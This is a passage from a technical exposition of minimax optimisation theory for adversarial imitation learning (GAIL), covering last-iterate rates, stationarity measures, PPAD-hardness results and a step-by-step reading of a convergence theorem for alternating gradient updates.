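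For f = xy − x², V(u) = (y − 2x, −x). If two points differ by a in x and by b in y, the inner product of the difference in V with the difference between the points is (b − 2a)a − ab = −2a². This is negative whenever the x-coordinates differ, so V is not monotone. For f = xy, the inner product is always zero. This is the borderline case, in which simultaneous steps circle the saddle point without approaching it.

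Even with monotonicity, the averaging bound does not apply to the last iterate, which people usually use. *ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that practitioners training generative adversarial networks keep the last iterate, or an average weighted towards recent iterates, so the classical theory does not fully explain their success.

When gradients are exact, we know how much more slowly the last iterate converges than the average of the iterates. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and then steps from the original point using that gradient. After T iterations, the average has a duality gap of order 1/T. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) proved in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* that the last iterate's gap is of order 1/√T and that this rate is tight. With constants of 1 and T = 10,000, the gap is 0.01 for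 the last iterate and 0.0001 for the average.

Noise makes the difference much larger. Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, recall that the last iterate of plain stochastic extragradient may fail to converge even on bilinear problems. The same is true of its optimistic variant, which reuses an earlier gradient to save a computation. Their remedy is to run either method on

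$$f(x,y)+\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|x\|^2-\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|y\|^2 ,$$

which is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. A larger τ damps the noise better but moves the solution further from that of the original problem. With τ suitably chosen, the duality gap of the last iterate on bounded sets falls like T^(−1/4) if T is known in advance, and like T^(−1/5) if it is not.

The previous best rate under comparable assumptions was about T^(−1/7). If the constants are 1, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 10⁴ iterations at the T^(−1/2) rate of averaged iterates, 10⁸ at T^(−1/4) and 10¹⁰ at T^(−1/5). None of the last-iterate methods that Zheng and colleagues compare reaches T^(−1/2). A GAIL user who keeps the final policy would therefore have only weak guarantees even if the objective were convex-concave.

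### The gradient of the value function

For nonconvex-concave problems, theorists replaced the duality gap with a weaker goal, finding a point x where Φ is nearly stationary. This goal accounts for the order of play, since Φ already includes the inner player's response, and it does not require a saddle point.

The simplest case is an objective that is strongly concave in y, which makes the best response y\*(x) unique. Lin and colleagues show that y\* then moves at most κ times as far as x does, that Φ is smooth with constant 2κL, and that

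$$\nabla\Phi(x)=\nabla_xf\big(x,\,y^*(x)\big).$$

The formula has no term for how y\* changes with x, because at a maximum small changes in y have no first-order effect on f. In the example with two valleys, the gradient of f in x is 2xy. Substituting y\* = x² − 1 for y gives 2x(x² − 1), which is the slope of (x² − 1)²/2.

An algorithm uses its current y_t in place of y\*(x_t), which is unknown. By smoothness, the error in the gradient is at most L‖y_t − y\*(x_t)‖. Convergence proofs for descent-ascent on these problems therefore depend on keeping y_t close enough to y\*(x_t), which moves as x_t changes.

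Φ can be convex even when f is concave in x for every fixed y. Jin and colleagues discuss the example f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², where the best response is y = 5x/2 and Φ(x) = 21x²/4, which has its minimum at 0. The pair (0, 0) is not a saddle point, because with y held at 0 the outer player could lower f by moving x in either direction. But once the inner player responds with y = 5x/2, any such move raises f above 0.

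### Kinks and the Moreau envelope

If f is concave but not strongly concave in y, there may be several best responses and Φ may have kinks. For example, if f = xy − x² with y in [−1, 1], every y is a best response to x = 0, and Φ(x) = |x| − x² has a kink there that is also a local minimum. Yet the slope of Φ is 0.96 at x = 0.02. Any test that requires a small slope rejects every point near the kink, however close, and an algorithm with finite steps will rarely land exactly on it.

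The kinks of Φ can only point downwards, like that of |x|, because Φ is a maximum of smooth functions. More precisely, Φ is weakly convex, meaning that Φ(x) + (c/2)‖x‖² is convex for some constant c. The smoothness constant L always works as c. In the example, c = 2 is enough because adding x² leaves |x|, which is convex.

The Moreau envelope uses this property to smooth out the kinks:

$$\widetilde\Phi(x)=\min_{w\in\mathcal X}\Big\{\Phi(w)+c\,\|w-x\|^2\Big\}.$$

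The envelope at x is the minimum over w of Φ(w) + c‖w − x‖², where the second term penalizes distance from x. The minimizing w is unique, and the envelope is differentiable with gradient 2c(x − w). A small gradient therefore means that the best trade-off between lowering Φ and staying near x is very close to x itself.

In the example, the envelope at x is the minimum over w of |w| − w² + 2(w − x)². For |x| ≤ ¼ the minimum is at w = 0, so the envelope is 2x² and its gradient is 4x. The gradient magnitude is therefore within a tolerance of 0.1 at every x within 0.025 of the kink at x = 0. At x = 0.02, for instance, the gradient is 0.08.

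Lin and colleagues prove the general version. If the envelope's gradient at x has norm at most ε, then the point w from the definition lies within ε/(2c) of x, and Φ has a subgradient of norm at most ε at w. (At a kink, the subgradients are the slopes between those on either side. For |x| at zero, they run from −1 to 1.) The condition therefore means that x is close to a nearly stationary point of Φ.

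### Stationarity of the pair

Φ and its envelope are hard to compute, since each evaluation requires solving a maximisation problem. Game stationarity uses only the gradients at the current pair:

$$\|\nabla_xf(x,y)\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad L\,\|y^+-y\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad y^+=\Pi_{\mathcal Y}\Big(y+\tfrac1L\nabla_yf(x,y)\Big).$$

Away from the boundary of 𝒴, L‖y⁺ − y‖ is the norm of the gradient in y. At the boundary, the projection removes the part of the gradient that points out of 𝒴. If x is also constrained, its gradient needs the same correction.

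The table compares the measures for f = xy − x². The last three columns give the sizes of the gradients, corrected for constraints.

| Pair (x, y) | Φ(x) | Duality gap | Envelope | Outer player | Inner player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.02, 0) | 0.0196 | 1.0196 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (½, 1) | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

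The pair (0, 1) has an optimal x but is not game stationary. Although y = 1 is a best response to x = 0, the outer player can lower the objective by changing x while y stays at 1. The pair (½, 1) is stationary under both measures even though x = ½ is a local maximum of Φ. Neither measure distinguishes minima from maxima, so a rate of convergence to stationary points does not show how good the point reached is.

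### Converting one measure into another

Under strong concavity, converting game stationarity to value stationarity can increase the tolerance by a factor of about κ. If the inner gradient has size δ, y can be as far as δ/μ from the best response, and that distance can change the outer gradient by L·δ/μ = κδ. For example, f(x, y) = xy − 0.005y² with y in [−1, 1] has a κ of about 100. At (0.001, 0), the outer gradient is 0 and the inner gradient is 0.001, but the best response is y = 0.1, so the gradient of Φ is 0.1, a hundred times the inner gradient. Lin and colleagues prove that a game tolerance of ε/(2κ) ensures a value tolerance of 2ε.

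Without strong concavity, the game tolerance has to be of order ε² to guarantee that the slope of Φ is of order ε. Let f(x, y) = ½x²y with x and y in [−1, 1], so that Φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) = ½x². At (0.1, 0) the outer gradient is 0 and the inner gradient is 0.005, but the slope of Φ is 0.1. Moving to x = 0.05 halves the slope and reduces the inner gradient to a quarter of its value, 0.00125. Lin and colleagues prove a general result of the same form, in which a game tolerance of ε²/max{1, LD} ensures an envelope gradient of at most 4ε + 4ε². Here D is the diameter of 𝒴 alone.

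The opposite conversion requires extra computation and loosens the tolerance by only a constant factor. Given an x that is value stationary to within ε, Lin and colleagues construct a pair that is game stationary to within 2ε under strong concavity and 4ε without it. The construction needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) exact gradients with strong concavity and ε⁻² without it. If the gradients are sampled, it needs on the order of ε⁻² and ε⁻⁴, respectively.

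Rates stated for different measures therefore cannot be compared by their exponents. Suppose, in the merely concave case, that method A reaches game tolerance ε with ε⁻⁴ samples and method B reaches value tolerance ε with ε⁻⁶. Converting A's guarantee to value stationarity means replacing ε with ε², which gives ε⁻⁸, a worse rate than B's. A lower bound also applies only to the measure it is stated for. *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) states its bounds for the Moreau envelope with c = L, and a faster rate for game stationarity would not contradict them.

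Small differences in definition also matter here. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Ostrovskii and colleagues found an error in the conversion proof of their 2020 paper. They repaired it by evaluating the outer gradient at y⁺ instead of y.

### Why concavity in the inner variable stays

Theorists gave up convexity in x but usually kept concavity in y. One reason is that, with concavity, y is a best response whenever the corrected gradient in y is zero. This can fail without concavity. For example, f = (x − y)² on [−1, 1]² is convex in y, and both gradients vanish at (0, 0). But y = 0 is the worst possible response to x = 0, since it gives f = 0 while the maximum, Φ(0), is 1.

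When f is not concave in y, the solution of the min-max problem need not be stationary. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with y between −2π and 2π. Φ has its minimum at the kink x = 0, where the best responses are y = −π and y = π. The gradient in x is 0.2y, which is about 0.63 in size at both of them. It vanishes only at y = 0, which minimizes f(0, y) instead of maximizing it. When f is concave in y, every point between two best responses is also a best response, which is why xy − x² has a stationary pair at its kink.

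Concavity also makes the search tractable. When gradient descent minimises a function with smoothness constant L, each step of 1/L times the gradient lowers the function by at least ε²/(2L) as long as the gradient norm exceeds ε. If the function can fall by at most Δ in total, the search ends within 2LΔ/ε² steps. Descent-ascent has no such guarantee, since one player lowers f while the other raises it. If f is concave in y, a proof can track the decrease in Φ or its envelope instead, provided that y stays close to its best response. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding a fixed point of descent-ascent is in general hard in a way that finding a fixed point of descent is not.

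Their result concerns PPAD, a complexity class of search problems that always have a solution but no known efficient algorithm. In the standard example, a short program describes an enormous directed graph in which every node has at most one predecessor and one successor. The task is to find another end of a path, given one end. Another end must exist, but following the path to it could take exponentially long. Computing Nash equilibria is also in PPAD. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class.

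In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) gave the first hardness result for game-stationary points. Such points always exist, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete. Their proof uses joint constraints, under which one player's allowed moves depend on the other's position. GAIL has no such constraints, since the reward parameters range over the same ball whatever the policy is. Later work pointed out that the result applies even when f is concave in y, so it is also a weak argument for assuming concavity.

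Bernasconi and Castiglioni closed this gap in February 2026 by proving PPAD-hardness when each player has a separate set of allowed moves. Two results followed within months:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, removed the reliance on unproved assumptions about PPAD. Any algorithm that learns about f only by querying values and gradients needs exponentially many queries in the worst case, even with unlimited computation between them.
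- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved that PPAD-hardness already arises for quadratic polynomials without squared terms, in which each variable appears in at most three products.

Both papers contrast this with the nonconvex-concave case, where the cost of finding a stationary point is polynomial in 1/ε and the dimension.

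Products of inner variables, such as y₁y₂, also arise between the layers of a neural-network reward, so concavity-based guarantees do not cover GAIL with such a reward. Bernasconi and Castiglioni suggest that computational hardness explains why adversarial training is so often difficult in practice. Their evidence is indirect, because their proofs rely on objectives designed to encode logic circuits, and an ordinary imitation task may not contain such circuits.

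## Conditions under which alternating updates converge in imitation learning

Alternating mini-batch updates reach a nearly stationary pair of policy and reward parameters in GAIL if the reward is linear in its parameters and has a quadratic penalty, and if the agent's behaviour changes smoothly with the policy parameters. Chen and colleagues proved this without assuming convexity in the policy parameters and without solving the inner maximisation before each policy step. However, the constants in their ε⁻⁴ bound on the number of samples are too large for the bound to predict how many samples an actual training run needs.

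### The regularised objective and its inner solution

The theorem concerns the problem

$$\min_{\omega}\;\max_{\|\theta\|\le B}\;F(\omega,\theta),\qquad F(\omega,\theta)=\theta^\top m(\omega)-\lambda H(\pi_\omega)-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

where m(ω) = 𝔼_{π_ω}[g] − 𝔼_{π\*}[g] is the feature mismatch, the learner's average features minus the expert's. In the lane example, which has a single feature, m = 0.15.

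Completing the square in θ gives

$$F(\omega,\theta)=\frac{\|m(\omega)\|^2}{2\mu}-\lambda H(\pi_\omega)-\frac{\mu}{2}\Big\|\theta-\frac{m(\omega)}{\mu}\Big\|^2 .$$

The reward parameters appear only in the last term, so the inner objective has curvature exactly μ in every direction, and its value depends only on the distance from θ to m/μ. The maximiser is the point of the ball nearest to m/μ:

$$\theta^*(\omega)=\Pi_B\!\left(\frac{m(\omega)}{\mu}\right).$$

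Chen and colleagues state the formula m/μ for the case without a bound on θ. Putting the maximiser back into F gives the value function:

$$\Phi(\omega)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\|m(\omega)\|^2}{2\mu}-\lambda H(\pi_\omega) & \text{if }\|m(\omega)\|\le\mu B,\\[2mm] B\|m(\omega)\|-\dfrac{\mu B^2}{2}-\lambda H(\pi_\omega) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the optimal θ is within its bound, the policy minimises the squared feature mismatch divided by 2μ, minus λ times the entropy. Chen and colleagues used μ = 0.3 and B = 1 in their experiments, so the switch between the two formulas occurs at a mismatch of 0.3. With those values and λ = 0, the lane example has θ\* = 0.5 and Φ = 0.0375.

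Without the penalty, the value function Φ would be B‖m‖, which has a kink at m = 0, where the learner matches the expert and training should end. The penalty smooths this kink. A smaller μ keeps Φ closer to B‖m‖ but also shrinks the smoothed region, where the mismatch ‖m‖ is below μB.

With exact gradients, one projected gradient step solves the inner problem. A step of size 1/μ from any θ gives θ + (1/μ)(m − μθ) = m/μ, and projecting that point onto the ball gives the maximiser. The inner problem takes more work without exact gradients because m is an average over the agent's long-run behaviour, which the algorithm has to estimate from new samples whenever the policy changes.

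The theorem does not cover reward networks with trainable hidden layers, whose features depend on θ. Chen and colleagues point out that it does apply beyond imitation learning to MMD-GANs, image generators whose inner player compares the average features of real and generated images in the same linear way.

### The two updates

Each iteration updates the reward parameters first and then takes the policy gradient at the new reward:

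$$\theta_{t+1}=\Pi_B\big(\theta_t+\eta_\theta\,\hat g_\theta(\omega_t,\theta_t)\big),\qquad \omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-\eta_\omega\,\hat g_\omega(\omega_t,\theta_{t+1}).$$

The estimates ĝ_θ and ĝ_ω average over independent batches of M_θ and M_ω samples. The reward gradient, m(ω) − μθ, requires only average features. The policy gradient must also account for the change in which states the agent visits, and the policy gradient theorem shows how:

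$$\nabla_\omega\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\omega}[r_\theta]=\mathbb E_{\pi_\omega}\big[\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(a\mid s)\;Q(s,a)\big],$$

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbb E\big[r_\theta(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E_{\pi_\omega}[r_\theta]\;\big|\;s_0=s,\,a_0=a\big].$$

The score, ∇log π, is the direction in ω that makes an action more likely. The action value Q is the total excess penalty, relative to the long-run average, from taking action a in state s.

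F depends on the expert only through a fixed vector, the expert's average features. The average over recorded demonstrations could replace this vector without changing the proof, and batches drawn at random from the recordings would then give unbiased estimates of the expert's part of the gradient. The stationary point would be for the problem defined by the recordings rather than the one defined by the expert.

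### What each assumption contributes

Chen and colleagues list five assumptions. Two of them, that the expert's trajectories mix quickly and that rewards have a common bound, are used mainly in a separate theorem about generalising from finite demonstrations. The convergence proof uses only one condition from these two, that the vectors describing states and actions have length at most 1.

**Lipschitz features.** The feature map g sends the zero input to zero and changes by at most ℓ times the change in its input. Chen and colleagues square the change in g when they state this condition, but their proofs use it without the square. It follows that ‖g‖ ≤ √2 ℓ and that no reward exceeds √2 ℓB in absolute value. The convergence proof uses only these bounds.

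Convergence proofs usually assume **unbiased gradients with bounded variance**, with bounds σ_θ² and σ_ω² for the two players. This assumption is harder to satisfy in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning because early samples from a run that starts in a fixed state do not follow the long-run distribution, and consecutive steps are correlated. Guan and colleagues list independent sampling among the limitations of earlier GAIL theory. Their analysis uses samples from a single continuing trajectory, which introduces a bias term that longer batches reduce.

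Estimating action values raises a similar problem because Q is an infinite sum. For discounted rewards, Guan and colleagues use an estimator that stops after a random number of steps. The run reaches step t with probability γ^(t/2), where γ is the discount factor, and the estimator weights the reward there by another γ^(t/2), so the expected contribution has the correct weight γ^t. Chen and colleagues use an average reward, which has no discount factor to set these probabilities and weights. Cutting the sum off after a fixed number of steps leaves a bias, which is small if the distribution of states the agent visits settles quickly.

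**Geometric mixing.** For every ω, the distribution of the state-action pair at time t approaches the long-run distribution d_{π_ω} geometrically:

$$\big\|\Pr(s_t,a_t)-d_{\pi_\omega}\big\|_{TV}\le\chi v^t,\qquad 0<v<1 .$$

The total variation distance on the left is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that the car leaves its lane with probability 0.05 per step and returns with probability 0.20. It then spends 20% of its time outside, and the distance to the long-run distribution shrinks by a factor of 0.75 at each step. If it starts outside, the excess penalty is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.45 + … = 3.2. With both probabilities ten times smaller, it still spends 20% of its time outside, but the factor is 0.975 and the excess penalty is 32. Mixing is what keeps action values finite, and the general bound is

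$$|Q(s,a)|\;\le\;Q_{\max}=\frac{2\sqrt2\,\ell B\chi}{1-v}.$$

Geometric mixing is a mild condition for a single policy, but the theorem requires the same χ and v for every policy. Consider an agent that switches between two rooms with probability σ(ω) at each step, where σ is the logistic function. The distance to the stationary distribution shrinks by the factor |1 − 2σ(ω)| at each step. This factor approaches 1 as ω goes to plus or minus infinity, so no v below 1 works for every ω, and the algorithm does not bound ω. In this example, the assumption would hold if every policy acted at random for some fixed share of the time.

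**Smooth policies.** The score has length at most b and is Lipschitz in ω with constant S. For a logistic policy with two actions, b = 1 and S = ¼. A neural-network policy satisfies both conditions only if its weights are bounded, because the gradient for one layer is proportional to the weights in the others. Chen and colleagues also assume that the long-run distribution and the action values are Lipschitz in ω, with constants L_d and L_Q.

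These last two conditions are less of an extra demand than they appear. Guan and colleagues derive both from mixing for discounted rewards, in the case where the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. With k actions, their counterpart of L_d is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{2}\Big(1+\lceil\log_v(1/\chi)\rceil+\frac1{1-v}\Big).$$

For two actions and χ = 1, that is about 3.5 when v = 0.75 and 29 when v = 0.975.

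Finally, the policy regulariser H is at most B_H, and its gradient is Lipschitz with constant S_H. The argument also works without this regulariser (λ = 0), but it requires μ > 0.

### The constants L_ω and S_ω

The assumptions about the policy enter the theorem through two numbers. L_ω limits how fast the policy gradient changes with ω. That gradient is an average of score times action value, so a change in ω can affect the scores, the action values and the distribution over which the average runs. Adding the three effects gives

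$$L_\omega=S\,Q_{\max}+b\,L_Q+2b\,Q_{\max}L_d .$$

The policy regulariser contributes a further λS_H, which Chen and colleagues' formula leaves out.

S_ω limits how fast the reward gradient changes with ω. Since that gradient is m(ω) − μθ, the question is how fast the learner's average features can change. Chen and colleagues treat each of the q features as a reward of its own, apply the policy gradient theorem to it, and arrive at

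$$S_\omega=\sqrt q\;b\,Q_{\max}.$$

This formula depends on the radius B through Q_max, but it should not, because the average features do not depend on θ. The error makes no difference when B = 1, but it makes the constant too small when B < 1. The √q is also unnecessary, because moving the long-run distribution by L_d in total variation changes the average of g by at most 2√2 ℓL_d, whatever the number of features. For the 512 frozen features in Chen and colleagues' experiments, √q is about 23.

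### The convergence theorem

The theorem holds for fixed step sizes that satisfy

$$\eta_\theta\le\min\Big\{\frac1{150\mu},\;\frac{7L_\omega+1}{150S_\omega^2},\;\frac1{100(2\mu+S_\omega)}\Big\},\qquad \eta_\omega\le\min\Big\{\frac{L_\omega}{S_\omega(8L_\omega+2)},\;\frac1{2L_\omega}\Big\},$$

together with a lower limit on the step-size ratio,

$$\rho=\frac{\eta_\theta}{\eta_\omega}\;\ge\;\frac{30L_\omega+5}{\mu}.$$

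Chen and colleagues measure progress by the expected squared gradients of the two players at the best iteration so far:

$$J_N=\min_{1\le t\le N}\Big\{\mathbb E\big\|\theta_t-\Pi_B\big(\theta_t+\nabla_\theta F(\omega_t,\theta_t)\big)\big\|^2+\mathbb E\big\|\nabla_\omega F(\omega_t,\theta_{t+1})\big\|^2\Big\}.$$

This is a form of game stationarity, with the policy gradient taken at the updated reward. For a tolerance of ε on the norms instead of their squares, the theorem requires

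$$N=c\,\big(C_0+4\sqrt2\,\ell B+\mu B^2+2\lambda B_H\big)\,\varepsilon^{-2},\qquad M_\theta,\,M_\omega\propto\varepsilon^{-2}.$$

C₀ depends on the starting point and c on the step sizes. Iterations times batch size gives the total of order ε⁻⁴.

The proof bounds the average over the run, not only the minimum, so the guarantee also holds for an iterate drawn at random.

Because the inner curvature is known exactly, converting the result to value stationarity is simple. For μ ≤ 1, an inner residual of size ε puts θ within ε/μ of the best response θ\*(ω), and that distance changes the policy gradient by at most S_ωε/μ. With exact gradients the reward step also moves θ closer to θ\*, so

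$$\|\nabla\Phi(\omega_t)\|\le\Big(1+\frac{S_\omega}{\mu}\Big)\varepsilon .$$

For S_ω = 1 and μ = 0.3, the gradient of Φ is at most 4.3 times the tolerance.

Chen and colleagues use "global convergence" to mean convergence from any starting point. Guan and colleagues use the term for reaching the lowest value of Φ, which is a much stronger property. Chen and colleagues' 2020 theorem does not rule out convergence to a poor stationary point.

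### Permitted step sizes

With L_ω = S_ω = 1 and μ = 0.3, the three limits on the reward step are 0.022, 0.053 and 0.00625, and the smallest applies. The reward step must be at least 35/0.3, or about 117, times the policy step, so the policy step can be at most 0.000054. The separate limit of 0.1 on the policy step therefore has no effect. A reward step of 0.00625 closes only 0.19% of the gap to the best response, whereas a step of 1/μ would close all of it.

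Even these constants are optimistic. The other rows of the table use Chen and colleagues' formulas for a logistic policy and one feature, with b = 1, S = ¼ and all other constants except the mixing factor v set to 1.

| Case (μ = 0.3) | L_ω | S_ω | Largest reward step | Smallest ratio ρ | Largest policy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both constants equal to 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.3 × 10⁻³ | 117 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
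| Logistic policy, v = 0.75 | 26 | 11 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,660 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Logistic policy, v = 0.975 | 256 | 113 | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,600 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

When mixing is ten times slower, the largest policy step is about 90 times smaller. The table holds L_d and L_Q fixed, but both also grow as mixing slows, so the true effect would be larger.

In practice, people use very different values. The workshop version by Chen and colleagues reports a reward step of 0.001 and policy steps of 0.0003 and 0.0005, so the reward step is 2 to 3.3 times the policy step. They chose these step sizes by tuning for the highest reward, not from the theorem.

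### Why the objective itself need not fall

F need not fall from one iteration to the next, because the two players push it in opposite directions. Write Δω_t = ω_t − ω_{t−1} and Δθ_t = θ_t − θ_{t−1}, and suppose for now that gradients are exact and θ stays inside the ball. The reward step raises F by at most ‖Δθ_{t+1}‖²/η_θ, because F is concave in θ. The policy step then lowers it by at least

$$\Big(\frac1{\eta_\omega}-L_\omega\Big)\|\Delta\omega_{t+1}\|^2 .$$

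Either step can change F more than the other. In the lane example, start from θ = 0 with λ = 0, let the share of time outside the lane be σ(ω), and use the step sizes from the first row of the table. The reward step raises F from 0 to 0.00014. The policy gradient at the new reward is only 0.00015, so the policy step lowers F by about 10⁻¹². F keeps rising for many iterations as the reward parameters approach their best response. This is expected, because F starts at 0 while Φ is 0.0375.

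### The potential function

The remedy is to track a quantity that does fall. The reward step has a useful property that follows directly from the update rule. Subtracting two consecutive reward updates gives

$$\Delta\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_\theta\mu)\,\Delta\theta_t+\eta_\theta\big(m(\omega_t)-m(\omega_{t-1})\big).$$

If the policy were fixed, each reward update would be 1 − η_θμ times the size of the previous one. A changing policy adds at most η_θS_ω‖Δω_t‖ to that size. The size of the reward updates is therefore a natural candidate for a decreasing quantity if the policy changes slowly.

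The weights on the two players' movements have to match, as the simple objective ωθ − (μ/2)θ² shows. Here the changes in movement are

$$\Delta\omega_{t+1}-\Delta\omega_t=-\eta_\omega\Delta\theta_{t+1},\qquad \Delta\theta_{t+2}-\Delta\theta_{t+1}=\eta_\theta\Delta\omega_{t+1}-\eta_\theta\mu\Delta\theta_{t+1}.$$

If we multiply the first equation by Δω_{t+1} and the second by (η_ω/η_θ)Δθ_{t+1}, then add them, the products of Δω and Δθ cancel, leaving −η_ωμ(Δθ_{t+1})² on the right. So ½(Δω)² + (η_ω/2η_θ)(Δθ)² tends to shrink at a rate set by μ. The products cancel because, in a minimax problem, the same coupling term enters one update with a minus sign and the other with a plus sign.

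Chen and colleagues add such a combination to F, with a large weight s and some small corrections:

$$\mathcal E_t=F(\omega_t,\theta_t)+s\Big[\Big(\tfrac12+\eta_\omega L_\omega\Big)\|\Delta\omega_t\|^2+\Big(\tfrac{\eta_\omega}{2\eta_\theta}-\tfrac{\mu\eta_\omega}{4}+\tfrac32\eta_\omega\eta_\theta\mu^2\Big)\|\Delta\theta_{t+1}\|^2+\tfrac{\mu\eta_\omega}{8}\|\Delta\theta_t\|^2\Big].$$

With noisy gradients, an expected value goes around every term. The central lemma is that this potential falls whenever either player moves, apart from noise:

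$$\mathcal E_{t+1}-\mathcal E_t\le-k_\omega\|\Delta\omega_{t+1}\|^2-k_\theta\|\Delta\theta_{t+1}\|^2+\text{noise}.$$

(The full statement has three further negative terms.) The two coefficients are

$$k_\omega=\frac1{2\eta_\omega}-s\,\eta_\omega\,\frac{7L_\omega+1+3\eta_\theta S_\omega^2}{2},\qquad k_\theta=\frac{s\mu\eta_\omega}{8}-\frac1{2\eta_\theta}-\frac{S_\omega+2\mu}{2}.$$

The potential has two parts, F and the movement terms, and a decrease in one offsets an increase in the other. The policy step can increase the movement terms, but it lowers F by enough to compensate, and this decrease gives the term 1/(2η_ω) in k_ω. The reward step raises F, which subtracts 1/(2η_θ) from k_θ, but the shrinking reward movements add sμη_ω/8.

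A larger s helps k_θ and hurts k_ω. Ignoring the smaller terms, both are positive when

$$\frac{4}{\mu\,\eta_\omega\eta_\theta}<s<\frac{1}{(7L_\omega+1)\,\eta_\omega^2},$$

and such an s exists only if ρ is greater than (28L_ω + 4)/μ. This is where the theorem's condition on the ratio comes from, with 30L_ω + 5 leaving some room for the terms ignored here. The room is narrow. In the first row of the table, the exact range for s runs from 40.2 million to 43.5 million, and Chen and colleagues' choice, s = 8/((58L_ω + 9)η_ω²), is 41.6 million. The condition is sufficient for this potential function to fall, but nothing in the argument shows that the algorithm itself would fail at a smaller ratio.

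The potential is bounded below because its movement terms are never negative and F is at least −(2√2 ℓB + μB²/2 + λB_H). Summing the lemma's inequality over N iterations therefore bounds the total squared movement of both players. Small movements imply small gradients, because ‖∇_ωF‖ equals ‖Δω_{t+1}‖/η_ω when gradients are exact, and the inner residual is at most ‖Δθ_{t+1}‖/η_θ. The average squared gradient is therefore at most a constant times 1/N, and the average gradient norm at most a constant times N^(−1/2).

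Converting movements into gradients sharply raises the iteration count when the steps are short. Chen and colleagues combine the smaller of k_ω and k_θ with the larger of 1/η_ω² and 1/η_θ². With unit constants, this gives about 1.25 × 10⁸/ε² iterations for each unit by which the potential can fall, even without noise. Part of this count comes from a loose bound, because the smaller coefficient belongs to the reward (k_θ ≈ 2.8, against k_ω ≈ 397) and the larger factor to the policy. Pairing each movement with its own coefficient reduces the count to about 8.8 × 10⁵/ε², which is still 88 million iterations per unit at a tolerance of 0.1.

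### Noise and large batches

With sampled gradients, every iteration adds noise to the potential. Summing and dividing by N as before gives

$$J_N\le\frac{K\,(\mathcal E_1-\mathcal E_N)}{N}+K\nu\Big(\frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{M_\theta}+\frac{\sigma_\omega^2}{M_\omega}\Big),$$

where K is the conversion factor just described and ν collects the coefficients of the noise. More iterations reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. For J_N to reach ε², the batches must grow like ε⁻².

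In this proof, shorter steps cannot substitute for larger batches, although they can in ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The noise in one reward update affects θ_t, and through it the direction of the next update, so the noise and that direction are correlated and their product does not average to zero. The proof bounds this product using the term ‖noise‖²/(2μ), which does not depend on the step size. K also grows as the steps shrink.

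The resulting batch sizes are far too large to be practical. With unit constants, ν is about 7,400, and the formula gives batches of roughly 4 × 10¹² σ²/ε² samples. Chen and colleagues' experiments used batches of at least 8,192 state-action pairs. The theorem establishes how the amount of sampling required scales with ε, but it does not explain why training works at the batch sizes people use.

Adversarial imitation does not always need large batches. The algorithm of Zhou and colleagues collects one learner trajectory per episode and reuses a fixed set of demonstrations throughout. Their penalty acts on the values of the reward instead of its parameters. With equal weights on the expert and the learner, it is

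$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\sum_{h}\Big(\mathbb E_{\mathrm{expert}}[r_h^2]+\mathbb E_{\pi}[r_h^2]\Big),$$

where h runs over the steps of an episode. In their proof, half of the curvature from this penalty keeps the reward updates stable. The other half cancels the leading part of the sampling error, including the error from reusing the same demonstrations. After K episodes with n demonstrations, the duality gap of the regularised problem is of order 1/K + 1/n, up to logarithmic factors.

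Their policy update has little in common with a gradient step on ω. Before every episode, it re-estimates action values from all past data, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions. It then computes the policy from a formula that also penalises distance from a reference policy. This update makes it possible to bound a duality gap, but the guarantee does not carry over to alternating gradient steps on a policy network.

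### Policy updates outside the theorem

The theorem covers only the plain policy gradient. Chen and colleagues describe extending it to natural policy gradient, TRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as challenging. But their experiments update the policy with PPO to avoid the instability of the plain gradient, so they do not test the algorithm the theorem covers.

The proof relies on the form of the plain gradient step to get a gradient from the policy's movement, by dividing by η_ω, and to cancel the cross terms between the players. A natural gradient step multiplies the gradient by a matrix that changes with the policy. PPO takes several steps on a surrogate objective that removes the incentive to move far from the old policy. Neither method moves the policy by a fixed multiple of the gradient of F, so the cross terms no longer cancel.

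Guan and colleagues prove convergence for natural gradient and a version of TRPO, using a different argument that relies on the structure of reinforcement learning. Their algorithms update the reward repeatedly before each policy step, so their results do not show whether these policy updates converge when each is paired with a single reward update.

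## Step-size ratio and order of updates

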